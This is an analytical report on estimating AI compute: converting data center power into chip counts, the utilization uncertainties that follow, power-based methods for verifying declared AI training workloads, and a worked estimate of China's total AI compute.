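If 80% of Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true IT power, the 80% interval for one known site has an uncertainty factor of about 2.0, because the error can go in either direction. Most other ranges in this field are 90% intervals, for which the equivalent factor is about 2.4 if the errors are lognormal. Several good sources can reduce this factor to about 1.4, as at Abilene. These factors apply to power capacity at a site whose cooling equipment analysts have identified correctly, and do not cover uncertainty about which chips the power supplies.

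In the total for all known sites, overestimates at some sites partly cancel underestimates at others. If the errors at the hub's 96 sites were independent, the estimate of total IT power would probably be within 10% of the true value. Errors that affect every site in the same way, such as a bias in the cooling model, would not cancel.

For all AI data centers worldwide, the coverage interval of 30 to 79% gives an uncertainty factor of 2.6, close to the factor for a single site. But better images of known sites would hardly reduce the worldwide factor, because it comes mainly from not knowing how much compute is outside those sites. It also depends on the sales estimates, without which the data center layer would have no upper limit.

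## From electrical power to installed compute and work done

The power that a data center can supply to its servers limits how many accelerators it can run. Satellite images, permits and grid records often reveal this power capacity when nobody has published a chip count. Converting the capacity into a chip count requires knowing how much power each accelerator needs, including its share of the power used by the server, network and cooling. Estimating how much work those chips do is a separate calculation with much larger errors.

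### Converting power into chips

The conversion takes three steps:

**IT power = total facility power ÷ peak PUE**

**chips = IT power ÷ (thermal design power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

**H100e = chips × H100e per chip**

Thermal design power (TDP) is the maker's rated maximum sustained power for the chip alone. The server overhead adds the power used by the ordinary processors, fans and other parts in the same server. The IT overhead adds the power used by equipment outside the AI servers, such as storage and network switches. Epoch AI sets the IT overhead at 1.14 for every type of chip, after consulting experts and studying the reference design for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 server.

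NVIDIA (2024) gives 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s, or 1,275 watts per chip. Each chip's TDP is 700 watts, so the server overhead is a factor of 1.82. Multiplying the 1,275 watts by the IT overhead gives about 1,450 watts of IT power per H100.

SemiAnalysis lists a TDP of 1,200 watts for each GPU in a GB200 system. Multiplying that by 1.74, Epoch AI's combined factor for server and IT overhead, gives about 2,090 watts. NVIDIA's reference architecture allows 1.2 megawatts for eight racks of 72 GPUs, or about 2,080 watts per GPU. The match is reassuring, but the two figures are not independent, because Epoch AI based its factor on NVIDIA's specifications for the same server.

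The table applies these figures to a facility with 100 megawatts of total power, counting each GB200-type GPU as 2.5 H100e.

| | Peak PUE 1.2 | Peak PUE 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 83.3 megawatts | 71.4 megawatts |
| Filled with H100s | 57,300 chips, 57,300 H100e | 49,100 chips, 49,100 H100e |
| Filled with GB200-type GPUs | 39,900 chips, 99,800 H100e | 34,200 chips, 85,500 H100e |

The facility's computing power depends more on the chip generation than on the PUE. Replacing H100s with GB200-type GPUs raises it by 74%, although fewer chips fit, while lowering the peak PUE from 1.4 to 1.2 raises it by only 17%.

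With Huawei's chips, the same facility would hold only 34,000 to 40,000 H100e, at the ratio of compute to IT power that Epoch AI estimates for Horinger. A GB200 site therefore has about 2.5 times as much computing power as a Huawei site using the same amount of electricity.

### How far each unknown moves the result

| Unknown | Values compared | Factor in H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the chip | Huawei's chips at Horinger, GB200 | 2.5 |
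| Generation of Nvidia chip | H100, GB200 | 1.7 |
| Power management | Standard, Nvidia's DSX Boost | 1.3 |
| Power of an H100 server | Rated 10.2 kilowatts, measured peak 8.4 | 1.2 |
| Peak PUE | 1.4, 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Power of a GB200 GPU with overheads | 2,090 watts, 1,900 watts | 1.1 |

Servers may never reach their rated power. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which H100 servers trained an image classifier and a language model. Power peaked at 8.4 kilowatts per server, 18% below the rating. An operator who plans around that peak can install 21% more servers on the same supply.

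Nvidia sells software for this purpose called DSX Boost, which adjusts power and moves work around a data center. Tom's Hardware reports that it allows about 30% more GPUs per megawatt. This gain probably overlaps with the gap between rated and measured power, because both depend on chips drawing less than their maximum. Multiplying the two factors would count some of the same spare power twice.

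The last row of the table draws on two power figures for the same hardware. Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputer hardware, puts a GB200 rack at around 120 kilowatts, or 1,670 watts for each of its 72 GPUs. IT overhead raises that to 1,900 watts per GPU, which implies 10% more chips for a given amount of power than Epoch AI's factor does.

Epoch AI's two default values for peak PUE come mostly from averages over time. The Uptime Institute, which surveys the industry, reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 megawatts, while Google averaged 1.09 across its sites in 2025. Peak PUE should be slightly higher than the average at the same site, since cooling takes more power on hot days.

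### Connection, rating and draw

A report that a site "uses 100 megawatts" can refer to at least five quantities, and each needs different treatment.

| Quantity | Meaning | Main risk when estimating chips |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | The most power the site can take from the grid | Too high if the owner has reserved power for later buildings |
| Backup capacity | The most power the site's emergency generators can supply | Too low if the generators cover only part of the load |
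| Rated power | The sum of the equipment's rated maximums | Too high if it includes equipment not yet installed |
| Peak draw | The highest power the site has taken | Too low if some chips were idle at the time |
| Average draw | Energy used in a period divided by its length | Too low, because demand varies |

Treating the full 304 megawatts of Horinger's substation as the site's current load would give 217 to 253 megawatts of IT power. That is 1.3 to 1.5 times the 170 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings already operating.

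Estimators also have to use the same kind of power figure for the facility and the server. A thousand H100 servers have a rated power of 10.2 megawatts but might draw 8.4 megawatts at their peak. Dividing the measured 8.4 megawatts by the rated 10.2 kilowatts per server gives 824 servers, an undercount of 18%.

Treating average draw as capacity causes a larger undercount. Suppose a 100-megawatt facility uses 613,000 megawatt-hours in a year, which might be the only figure it reports under an energy-disclosure law. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average of 70 megawatts, and an estimate based on that figure would miss 30% of the facility's chips. Dividing average draw by peak PUE adds a smaller error. If the average PUE is 1.09 and the estimator uses the peak of 1.2, average IT power comes out 9% too low.

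### On-site generation and other loads

Grid records cover only the electricity that crosses the connection to the site. Some data centers have their own power plants, often gas turbines, and the industry calls this supply "behind the meter" because the utility's meter does not record it. The basic sum is:

**power for AI = grid draw + on-site generation − power for other loads**

Suppose a campus takes 60 megawatts from the grid and generates 50 with its own turbines. Ordinary cloud servers and their cooling use 10, so 100 megawatts go to the AI equipment. An estimator with only the grid record would infer at most 60 and miss at least 40% of the AI load. If the turbines ran only in emergencies, adding their capacity to the grid draw would overstate the load by 50 megawatts.

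Grid records can also mislead about timing. According to Epoch AI, companies use on-site power to open a data center sooner, but almost always connect it to the grid eventually. When they do, its grid draw may jump even though they haven't installed any new chips.

Announcements of future power demand are another source. Epoch AI uses the new loads that the grid operator MISO reported in 2024, many of which were large data centers. Such figures describe the power customers expect to need, so they are better evidence of planned capacity than of installed chips.

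Non-AI loads make an estimate of AI compute too high, the opposite of the effect of on-site generation. If ordinary servers account for 20% of a campus's power and an estimator assigns all of it to AI, the H100e total will be 25% too high. The whole campus may share one utility meter, so separating the loads usually requires readings from individual buildings or server rows.

### From capacity to operations

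Once the number of chips is known, the work they can do depends on how long they run and on their utilization. The 100-megawatt facility holds about 100,000 H100e if filled with GB200-type GPUs. A cluster of 100,000 H100e has a peak rate of 1.979 × 10^20 operations per second, so at full speed it would perform 1.54 × 10^27 operations in 90 days (7.776 million seconds).

| | 30% utilization | 50% utilization |
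|---|---|---|
| Operations in 90 days | 4.6 × 10^26 | 7.7 × 10^26 |
| Multiple of 10^25 | 46 | 77 |
| Multiple of 10^26 | 4.6 | 7.7 |
| Time to reach 10^25 | 47 hours | 28 hours |
| Time to reach 10^26 | 19 days | 12 days |

The lower threshold comes from the EU's AI Act and the higher one from US Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations from October 2023. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) note in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the US government rescinded the order in January 2025.

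The EU threshold is low compared with today's clusters. About 2,200 H100s at 30% utilization, or 1,300 at 50%, could reach it in 90 days. They would need two to three megawatts of IT power, far less than the sites that researchers can reliably find from the air use. Reaching 10^26 operations in the same time would take ten times as many chips and 19 to 31 megawatts.

These totals assume that the whole cluster trains one model. The thresholds apply to a single model's training, so a developer that divides the same chips among several models may keep each one below the threshold. An estimate based on capacity is therefore an upper limit for any one run.

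Developers usually state utilization as a share of the chip's peak in the number format they used, whereas H100e is based on the 8-bit peak, which is twice the 16-bit peak. A 16-bit run at 40% utilization therefore achieves 20% of the 8-bit rate, and applying the 40% directly to an H100e total would double the estimated number of operations.

### Why power does not show the rate of computation

A power meter can show that chips are running, but not how many useful operations they perform. According to Baker and colleagues, utilization can range from below 1% to about 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software.

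Text generation shows how a busy chip can have such low utilization. An H100 serving a single user spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. It performs two operations in the time it could perform about 591, or about 0.3% of its peak rate, even though its memory is working at full speed and drawing power.

There are also two ways to count the operations. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the calculation requires, while hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) also counts operations that the chip repeats. In training, the model processes data during the forward pass. The chip then uses the intermediate results during the backward pass to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Storing all of these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and compute them again.

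The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. If the forward pass counts as one unit, a training step requires three units. A chip that repeats the entire forward pass performs four, which makes its HFU a third higher than its MFU. For example, an HFU of 48% would correspond to an MFU of 36%. A run of 0.9 × 10^25 model operations would involve 1.2 × 10^25 hardware operations, so whether it exceeded 10^25 could depend on which operations are counted.

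A chip uses power even when it performs no operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle Nvidia A100 at 63 watts when cold and 96 watts just after heavy work. An outside meter does not show which idle state the chip is in, so the energy left for computation is uncertain even before it is converted into operations.

### Three ways to account for declared work

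Baker and colleagues describe three ways for an inspector to check whether an operator's declared work accounts for all the use of a known data center. Each compares the total use with the part that the declared work accounts for. All three require separate evidence that the declared work took place, which could come from repeating parts of it on trusted hardware.

**Option A: chip-hours with assumed efficiency.** The inspector counts the hours during which each chip was active, for instance with electricity meters on the equipment that supplies each server. The declared operations explain part of that total:

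**chip-hours explained = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed MFU)**

Under this option, the inspector assumes a high MFU, close to the highest achievable, so that an operator cannot gain hidden capacity by running its workloads more efficiently than expected. An honest but less efficient operator may then appear to have unexplained chip-hours.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, at 30% utilization and truthfully declares 4.6 × 10^26 operations. If the inspector assumes 50% utilization, the declaration accounts for only 130 million chip-hours, and the remaining 40% of the total looks suspicious. Assuming 30% for everyone would clear this operator, but it would also let an operator capable of 50% leave 40% of its chip-hours undeclared.

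Baker and colleagues suggest using the best efficiency achievable in practice, instead of a large overestimate, and helping inefficient operators reach it. They expect limited gains from this help because training runs already commonly achieve an MFU of about 50%. The estimate of achievable efficiency would still have substantial error bars, since it depends on model type and cluster size.

**Option B: operations inferred from power.** Here the inspector estimates the total number of operations from the energy the chips used:

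**hardware operations = energy used for computing × operations per joule**

**hardware operations explained = declared model operations × (HFU ÷ MFU)**

This option assumes that the inspector knows how many operations the chips perform per joule and that the operator repeats no more operations than the agreed ratio allows. The strictest ratio is 1, which allows no repetition. An honest developer that repeats every forward pass has a ratio of 1.33, so its declaration would explain only 75% of the operations. An agreement could set a higher limit or forbid repetition, although forbidding it would make training much less efficient. When chips run a finished model, HFU and MFU are normally equal, so the second assumption is less of a problem.

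The first assumption is the harder one. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy per operation on an A100 as it multiplied matrices. They tested 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location:

| What the inspector knows | Energy per operation (picojoules) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the number format | 0.79–19.5 | 25 |
| The chip used 16-bit floating-point numbers | 1.10–2.19 | 2.0 |

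Number format accounted for most of the spread, typically a factor of 13.5. Data values accounted for a factor of 1.9, because different values make different numbers of transistors switch. Fetching data from farther away on the chip made a difference of only 4%, though workloads that depend more on memory would probably show a larger effect. The team could not control the clock speed, and estimated from device physics that changes in supply voltage could add a factor of about 1.5.

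One kilowatt-hour of computing energy would therefore correspond to 1.6 to 3.3 × 10^18 16-bit operations. If the number format is unknown, the range is 0.18 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations.

Kimpson and colleagues also calculated how much undeclared work could be consistent with a chip's power record. For a chip whose declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the limit was 116% of everything the chip could do in that format over the same period, so power alone ruled out very little. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work in the same operating state. Both figures are upper bounds because the calculation uses the least favorable measured value for every unknown. The measurements came from a few chips in a laboratory and relied on the chips' own energy counters.

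A wrong figure for operations per joule could make an honest operator look guilty. Some services sacrifice throughput to answer users faster, which changes their energy efficiency. Baker and colleagues note that the inspector might be able to infer only a list of possible workloads, with one number of operations if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

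**Option C: expected physical signatures.** The inspector again counts active chip-hours, but accepts an hour as explained only if measurements from that hour match the pattern expected from verified work. The pattern could be the rise and fall of power use or data traffic. The inspector could record the expected pattern by running the same work on similar trusted hardware, or the operator could predict it with a model.

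This option assumes that each workload has a distinctive pattern that stays stable across chips and over time. Correctly declared work will not match the record if a software update or a different mix of users changes the pattern, or if the inspector never recorded that workload.

Baker and colleagues propose combining some of the options. Signatures can support an assumption about efficiency, because a new algorithm that makes a workload unexpectedly efficient may also change its power pattern. Options A and B conflict in training, because one assumes that MFU is as high as possible and the other may assume that MFU equals HFU, which is often not the case in efficient training.

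Under any of the options, scientific simulations or rendering on the same GPUs would show up as GPU use that no AI workload accounts for. Operators could move this work to ordinary processors, or inspectors could verify it by another method.

Where electricity is measured affects both cost and error. A few standard electricity meters can cover a whole data center, but the inspector has to subtract the energy used by cooling, network equipment and ordinary processors. Measuring each chip avoids most of that subtraction, but might require new parts between thousands of chips and their power supplies.

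### Experiments that identify workloads from power

Knowing only that a cluster was training, not serving users, would make estimates of its use much more precise. An estimator could assume a utilization of something like 30% to 50%, instead of anything from 1% to 90%. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether measurements can distinguish training from serving.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, covering training, inference and unrelated work such as video processing. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed above 90% when they trained it on one data center GPU and tested it on another, but often fell below 50% when they trained it on consumer chips and tested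 it on data center chips. Because the readings come from the chip itself, an inspector would also need protected hardware to be sure they were genuine.

An external sensor avoids that dependence. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updates the model's parameters, because memory speed limits that step. The classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the samples, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

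Both classifiers learned from labeled examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested Option C, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. Its detector learned only from examples of declared work: generating text, reading prompts and sitting idle. It then flagged anything that looked different, and in one check it flagged every recording of ordinary training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. Without idle time in the examples, however, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. An incomplete record can thus make an honest operator look like a persistent violator, although such an obvious failure would at least alert the inspector to the problem. The tests used a 168-million-parameter model on one chip, so the results may not carry over to a large cluster.

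Measuring every chip may be impractical, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a single meter for the whole facility can detect training. In large training runs, all the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the facility's power rises and falls with the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm, because requests constantly join and leave the batch. The method follows the training rhythm as it slowly speeds up or slows down. When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needed only two meter readings a second.

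These results come from simulated power data, and the team itself chose how large the fluctuations from inference would be. In the simulation, the main workload accounted for 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The method detects a regular cycle, so other computing with a similar cycle triggers it too. A test at a real data center would show how often that happens.

Small false-alarm rates can still produce many accusations:

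| Experiment | Reported false alarms | What the same rate would mean at scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 3.06% of runs without training | 306 in every 10,000 honest jobs |
| Kimpson, one chip | One in 8.8 hours | About 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated facility | 1% of five-minute periods | About three a day at one facility |

Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are undeclared training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detects 98.9% of training runs, so it would catch about 99 of them. It would also flag about 303 of the 9,900 other jobs, so three quarters of its alarms would be false. An inspector would need repeated alarms or other evidence before accusing anyone. The rate from the one-chip test is especially uncertain because it is based on a single alarm.

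None of these classifiers measures how many operations took place. Even when one correctly identifies that a cluster was training, the inspector still has to estimate the cluster's utilization.

### Separate uncertainties for capacity and use

The capacity ranges below are for a facility known to have 100 megawatts of total power. They combine a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 with the different server power figures above, but leave out the possible 30% gain from power management. The ranges for use assume that the number of chips is known or, where noted in the table, that the energy is known. None of the ranges is a 90% interval.

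| Quantity | Range | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, all H100s | 49,000–70,000 H100e | 1.4 |
| Capacity, H100s or GB200-type GPUs | 49,000–110,000 H100e | 2.2 |
| Capacity, Huawei chips also possible | 34,000–110,000 H100e | 3.2 |
| Use, 8-bit training | 30–50% of peak | 1.7 |
| Use, 8-bit or 16-bit training | 15–50% of 8-bit peak | 3.3 |
| Use, inferred from energy, 16-bit format known | 1.10–2.19 picojoules per operation | 2.0 |
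| Use, inferred from energy, format unknown | 0.79–19.5 picojoules per operation | 25 |
| Use, workload unknown | 1–90% of peak | 90 |

If the power figure comes from satellite images, the uncertainty factors for capacity are larger, because the power estimate for a single site is already uncertain by a factor of about 2.4.

In an estimate of a training run's total operations, the uncertainty in capacity is multiplied by the uncertainty in use. If the 100-megawatt facility holds either H100s or GB200-type GPUs and spends 90 days on one 8-bit run, it performs between 2.3 × 10^26 and 8.4 × 10^26 operations, a 3.7-fold range. Even the low end is above the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations, so the estimate is good enough to show that the run exceeded both. For a run of that length, it would be unclear whether the run exceeded 10^25 operations only at facilities of about 1.2 to 4.4 megawatts,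 and 10^26 only at facilities of about 12 to 44 megawatts.

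## Combining the layers: China's AI compute as a worked case

No single layer gives a total for China. Outsiders have sized only some of its data centers, and Federal Reserve staff leave China out of their chart of planned clusters because they have so little information about the clusters there. Aqib Zakaria, writing for ChinaTalk, estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e by adding up the chips that Chinese companies get through each route. In a companion article, Nick Corvino starts from the work that China's chips have to do and reaches almost the same number.

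### Four routes to a chip

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Uncertainty factor | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 1.4 | 16% |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 7.0 | 16% |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 2.0 | 32% |
| Remote access abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 3.0 | 36% |

Legal imports are the part known most accurately, because the sellers are listed companies and Nvidia designed most of these chips for China alone. H20s account for about 224,000 H100e of legal imports and H800s for about 116,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from about 198,000 A100s, equivalent to only 62,000 H100e, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and estimators have to guess China's share.

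Huawei accounts for 78% of domestic production. The next largest supplier is Alibaba's chip company T-Head, with 470,000 chips but only 70,500 H100e. Some of the smaller makers' figures stop in mid-2025, so this part is slightly out of date as well as uncertain.

The smuggling figure combines CNAS's estimate for 2024 with ChinaTalk's own estimate for 2025. ChinaTalk counts each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. Using Epoch AI's conversion, which gives 103,000 H100e, would lower the national total by only about 1%.

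ChinaTalk estimated remote access, meaning chips rented abroad, by assigning a range to each known project and adding the ranges through repeated random sampling. The largest project is the cluster that ByteDance uses in Johor, Malaysia, and Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The ranges for American, European and other Asian data centers come from tender documents and press reports. ChinaTalk then scaled up the total to allow for undiscovered rentals. It also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute serves Chinese companies, and none would say.

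Smuggling and remote access account for 77% of the gap between the low and high estimates of the total, although they supply only about half of the compute. Smuggling has a much larger uncertainty factor than remote access, but remote access widens the range slightly more because its median is larger. Knowing legal imports exactly would narrow the range by less than 6%.

### Adding the errors

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e for the total. The four lower ends in the table add up to 1.75 million and the four upper ends to 4.8 million, so the published range is the sum of the parts' ranges. The smuggling range is also a sum, with the 2024 and 2025 lower ends (17,500 and 176,000) added together, and likewise the upper ends (780,000 and 565,000).

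Adding the ends gives a true 90% interval only if all the errors move together. Smuggling would have to be at the top of its range whenever Huawei's output, remote access and old A100 sales were at the top of theirs. If the errors are independent, a high value in one part will often meet a low value in another, and the total varies less. A rough calculation for that case is:

**error in the total = √(error 1² + error 2² + error 3² + error 4²)**

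Each error here is the distance from a part's median to one end of its interval. The distances to the lower ends are 65,000, 258,500, 344,000 and 426,000 H100e. The square root of the sum of their squares is 609,000, compared with 1.09 million from plain addition. The same calculation for the upper ends gives 1.20 million instead of 1.97 million. The medians add up to 2.84 million, so the range becomes 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e.

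| Assumption about the errors | Range (millions of H100e) | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|---|
| All four move together | 1.75–4.8 | 2.8 |
| Smuggling and remote access move together, the rest are independent | 2.1–4.5 | 2.2 |
| Smuggling and remote access have a correlation of 0.5, the rest are independent | 2.1–4.3 | 2.0 |
| All four are independent | 2.2–4.0 | 1.8 |

Treating the parts as lognormal gives nearly the same range for independent errors, but a median of 2.9 to 3.0 million. The median of the sum rises because smuggling and remote access could be much further above their medians than below them. Epoch AI reports the same effect in its smuggling estimate, where averaging two skewed distributions raised the combined median.

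Complete dependence is hard to defend. The number of A100s that Nvidia sold in China before October 2022 has no obvious connection to the number of GPUs that ByteDance rents in Malaysia. Some errors may even offset each other. If the roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Megaspeed's sites are in China, they belong under smuggling. If they are in another Malaysian building, Chinese customers may be renting them. Moving them from one part to the other changes both but not the total. Companies that can rent abroad also have less reason to buy from smugglers.

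Assuming complete independence is too optimistic. The smuggling and remote access estimates both include an allowance for undetected activity, and an analyst who sets one allowance too low will probably set the other too low as well. Epoch AI handled a similar problem in its smuggling model by adding a random shock that moves all parts of 2025 in the same direction. A moderate correlation between smuggling and remote access serves the same purpose here, so the third row of the table, 2.1 to 4.3 million, is the most defensible of the four.

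That range is only as reliable as the four intervals behind it, and the interval for smuggling in 2025 is probably too narrow. ChinaTalk claims confidence only "within an order of magnitude", which is much less precise than its 90% range implies. The wider published range may be safer to quote because the inputs are doubtful, not because their errors are all correlated.

### Whether rented chips are China's

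Excluding chips rented through remote access lowers ChinaTalk's total from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors are independent. Including or excluding rented chips therefore changes the total by more than almost any correction to the data could.

Whether to count rented chips depends on what the total is for. An estimate of which models Chinese companies could train this year should include them, since a developer can train on a GPU in Johor as well as on one in Beijing. An estimate of what China could keep running in a crisis should exclude them, because the owner or the host government can end the rental. Comparisons between countries should also exclude them, because they already appear in other countries' totals and would be counted twice. China has about 14% of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 if rented chips count, and about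 9% if they don't.

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader's comment under the article disputes this, and the reader seems to be right. The chips in a training cluster exchange results with one another, so their distance from the engineers hardly matters. Latency would be a problem only for a run spread over distant sites. The reader thinks that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle.

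The size of this part is also in dispute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a lower bound of 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is an estimate of how much of the compute that US labs do not rent Chinese companies could be using. It is nearly half the world's stock at the end of 2025, so very little has been ruled out. According to the article, 670,000 is more likely if press reports are accurate. That figure would lower ChinaTalk's total to about 2.5 million. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* implies an even smaller amount, because it puts the rented share at about a fifth of China's total. With 1.8 million H100e inside the country, that share would be about 450,000, which is below the bottom of ChinaTalk's own interval.

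### Working backward from demand

Corvino estimates how much computing China's AI services and training runs require, then works out how many chips would be needed to supply it, so the method needs no shipment data.

| Step | Calculation | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Inference running around the clock | Sum of all workloads | 237,000 |
| Chips deployed for inference | 237,000 ÷ 55% utilization | 431,000 |
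| Chips set aside for training | 298 million H100e-hours a year ÷ 2,336 hours per chip | 128,000 |
| Minimum installed base | Inference plus training | 558,000 |
| Whole fleet | 558,000 ÷ 20% | 2.8 million |

"Utilization" in this table means the share of chips that are working, rather than the share of peak operations they achieve. The 2,336 hours come from assuming that training chips run for four months a year and are busy 80% of that time.

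Corvino bases some of his workload estimates on published figures. OpenAI has disclosed that about 200 organizations each use more than a trillion tokens of its services a year, and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. At the 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour that Corvino assumes, those minimums would occupy 41,000 H100e year-round. He adds guesses for other American suppliers and puts Chinese business use at 40% of the total, or 50,000 H100e. For training, he starts from the 2.8 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model and raises that by half because he believes Chinese developers understate their compute. He then estimates how many such runs each group of developers carries out.

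The estimates for other workloads rest on almost no evidence. Corvino assigns 45,000 H100e to surveillance, military and industrial systems together, and this is the figure he is least confident in. He also appears to make a mistake in allotting only about 1,000 H100e to 300 million casual users who each use 1,000 tokens a day. At 800,000 tokens per H100e-hour, they would need nearly 16,000 H100e, unless their queries run on much smaller models. Correcting this would raise the final total by about 5%.

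The last step, dividing by the share of the fleet in use, matters far more than any of these workloads because it multiplies everything before it by five. Corvino considers a share of 10 to 30% plausible, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, a threefold range. He based the range on conversations and other people's estimates. ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* draws on two Chinese articles that describe idle capacity despite the export controls. This makes a low share believable but doesn't help in choosing between 10% and 30%.

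The calculation may also count the same idle time twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. By that definition, he should divide the number of chips in use at that moment, which is 237,000 for inference plus a yearly average of about 34,000 for training. Dividing that sum, 271,000, by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published total. Corvino instead divides 558,000, which already includes chips that sit idle overnight or between training runs. His total is right only if the 20% means the share of chips that belong to working clusters. In that case, fewer than one chip in ten is in use at any given moment.

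The same assumption distorts his scenarios for the end of 2026. He calculates that China's fleet would reach about 11 million H100e if inference grows fivefold. But that much work requires a minimum of only 2.3 million, less than ChinaTalk says China can already access. A country with so many idle chips would probably use them before buying eight million more. It would also have trouble finding that many to buy, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100e in 2026. The supply estimate therefore limits how high a demand estimate can plausibly go.

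### What the matching totals prove

Zakaria and Corvino say they did not compare numbers until both had finished. Their totals differ by about 2%, which ChinaTalk suggests means they may be on the right track. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later restated the result as 2.5 to 2.8 million, a far narrower range than either method supports.

If both methods are right on average and their errors are as large as their ranges suggest, their results should differ by a factor of more than 1.35 half the time. They should come within 10% of each other about one time in six, and within 2% about one time in thirty. The near-perfect match is therefore mostly luck, even if both methods work.

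A second estimate is still useful if its errors are independent. Under the same assumptions, combining the two reduces the uncertainty factor from 2.7 to about 2.1. This reduction comes from having a second estimate, not from how closely the two agree, so it would be much the same if Corvino had arrived at 2.2 million. A large disagreement would have been more informative, because a demand-side estimate of 15 million H100e would have meant that at least one of the methods was wrong.

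The two totals may also not describe the same chips. Corvino's fleet consists of chips China has bought, while more than a third of ChinaTalk's supply total is rented. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is closer to 1.8 million, though Corvino's workloads presumably include some that run on rented chips. Removing the double-counted idle time lowers his total to 1.4 million, and the two estimates again differ by less than their ranges. Estimates with ranges this wide can agree under several incompatible interpretations, so their agreement is weak evidence for any one of them.

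### Epoch AI's shares and the official figure

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, which equals a little more than 1 million H100e. The estimate covers legal imports and Huawei's Ascends, for which ChinaTalk counts 1.16 million H100e. The two figures should be close, because ChinaTalk took most of its numbers for these chips from Epoch AI.

The estimate from customs records is more independent. Applying Epoch AI's share of about 10% for China to the stock at the end of 2025 gives roughly 2 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside the country is 1.8 million, which rises to 2 million if Epoch AI's median for smuggling replaces ChinaTalk's.

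The Chinese government's own total is 1.59 million petaflops (1,590 exaflops) for the end of 2025, published by the National Data Administration, the agency responsible for data policy. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), on the website of a Chinese trade promotion body, gives the number without a bit length. Gao's *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), a news agency report on the same document, specifies 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16).

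At 16 bits, the official figure equals about 1.6 million H100e. This is 12% less than ChinaTalk's count of chips inside China, which is 1.8 million with smuggled chips and 1.4 million without them. The similarity does not strongly confirm ChinaTalk's count, because it is unclear what the agency counts. The official total may include older accelerators that ChinaTalk leaves out, or omit chips that their owners chose not to report. If operators reported Nvidia's sparse ratings, their Nvidia chips would count double.

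The figure's history gives more reason for caution. In late August 2025, the head of the same agency put the total at 780,000 petaflops, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). If both numbers are 16-bit, China added about 820,000 H100e in four months. SemiAnalysis estimates that all the Ascends Huawei shipped that year amounted to only 555,000 H100e, and official Nvidia sales to China had stopped by then. The increase seems more likely to come from a wider survey, a different number format or an outdated August figure than from so much new hardware.

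*我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that in December the national computing platform could directly monitor 857,000 petaflops, or 54% of the year-end total. The rest must come from some other kind of reporting.

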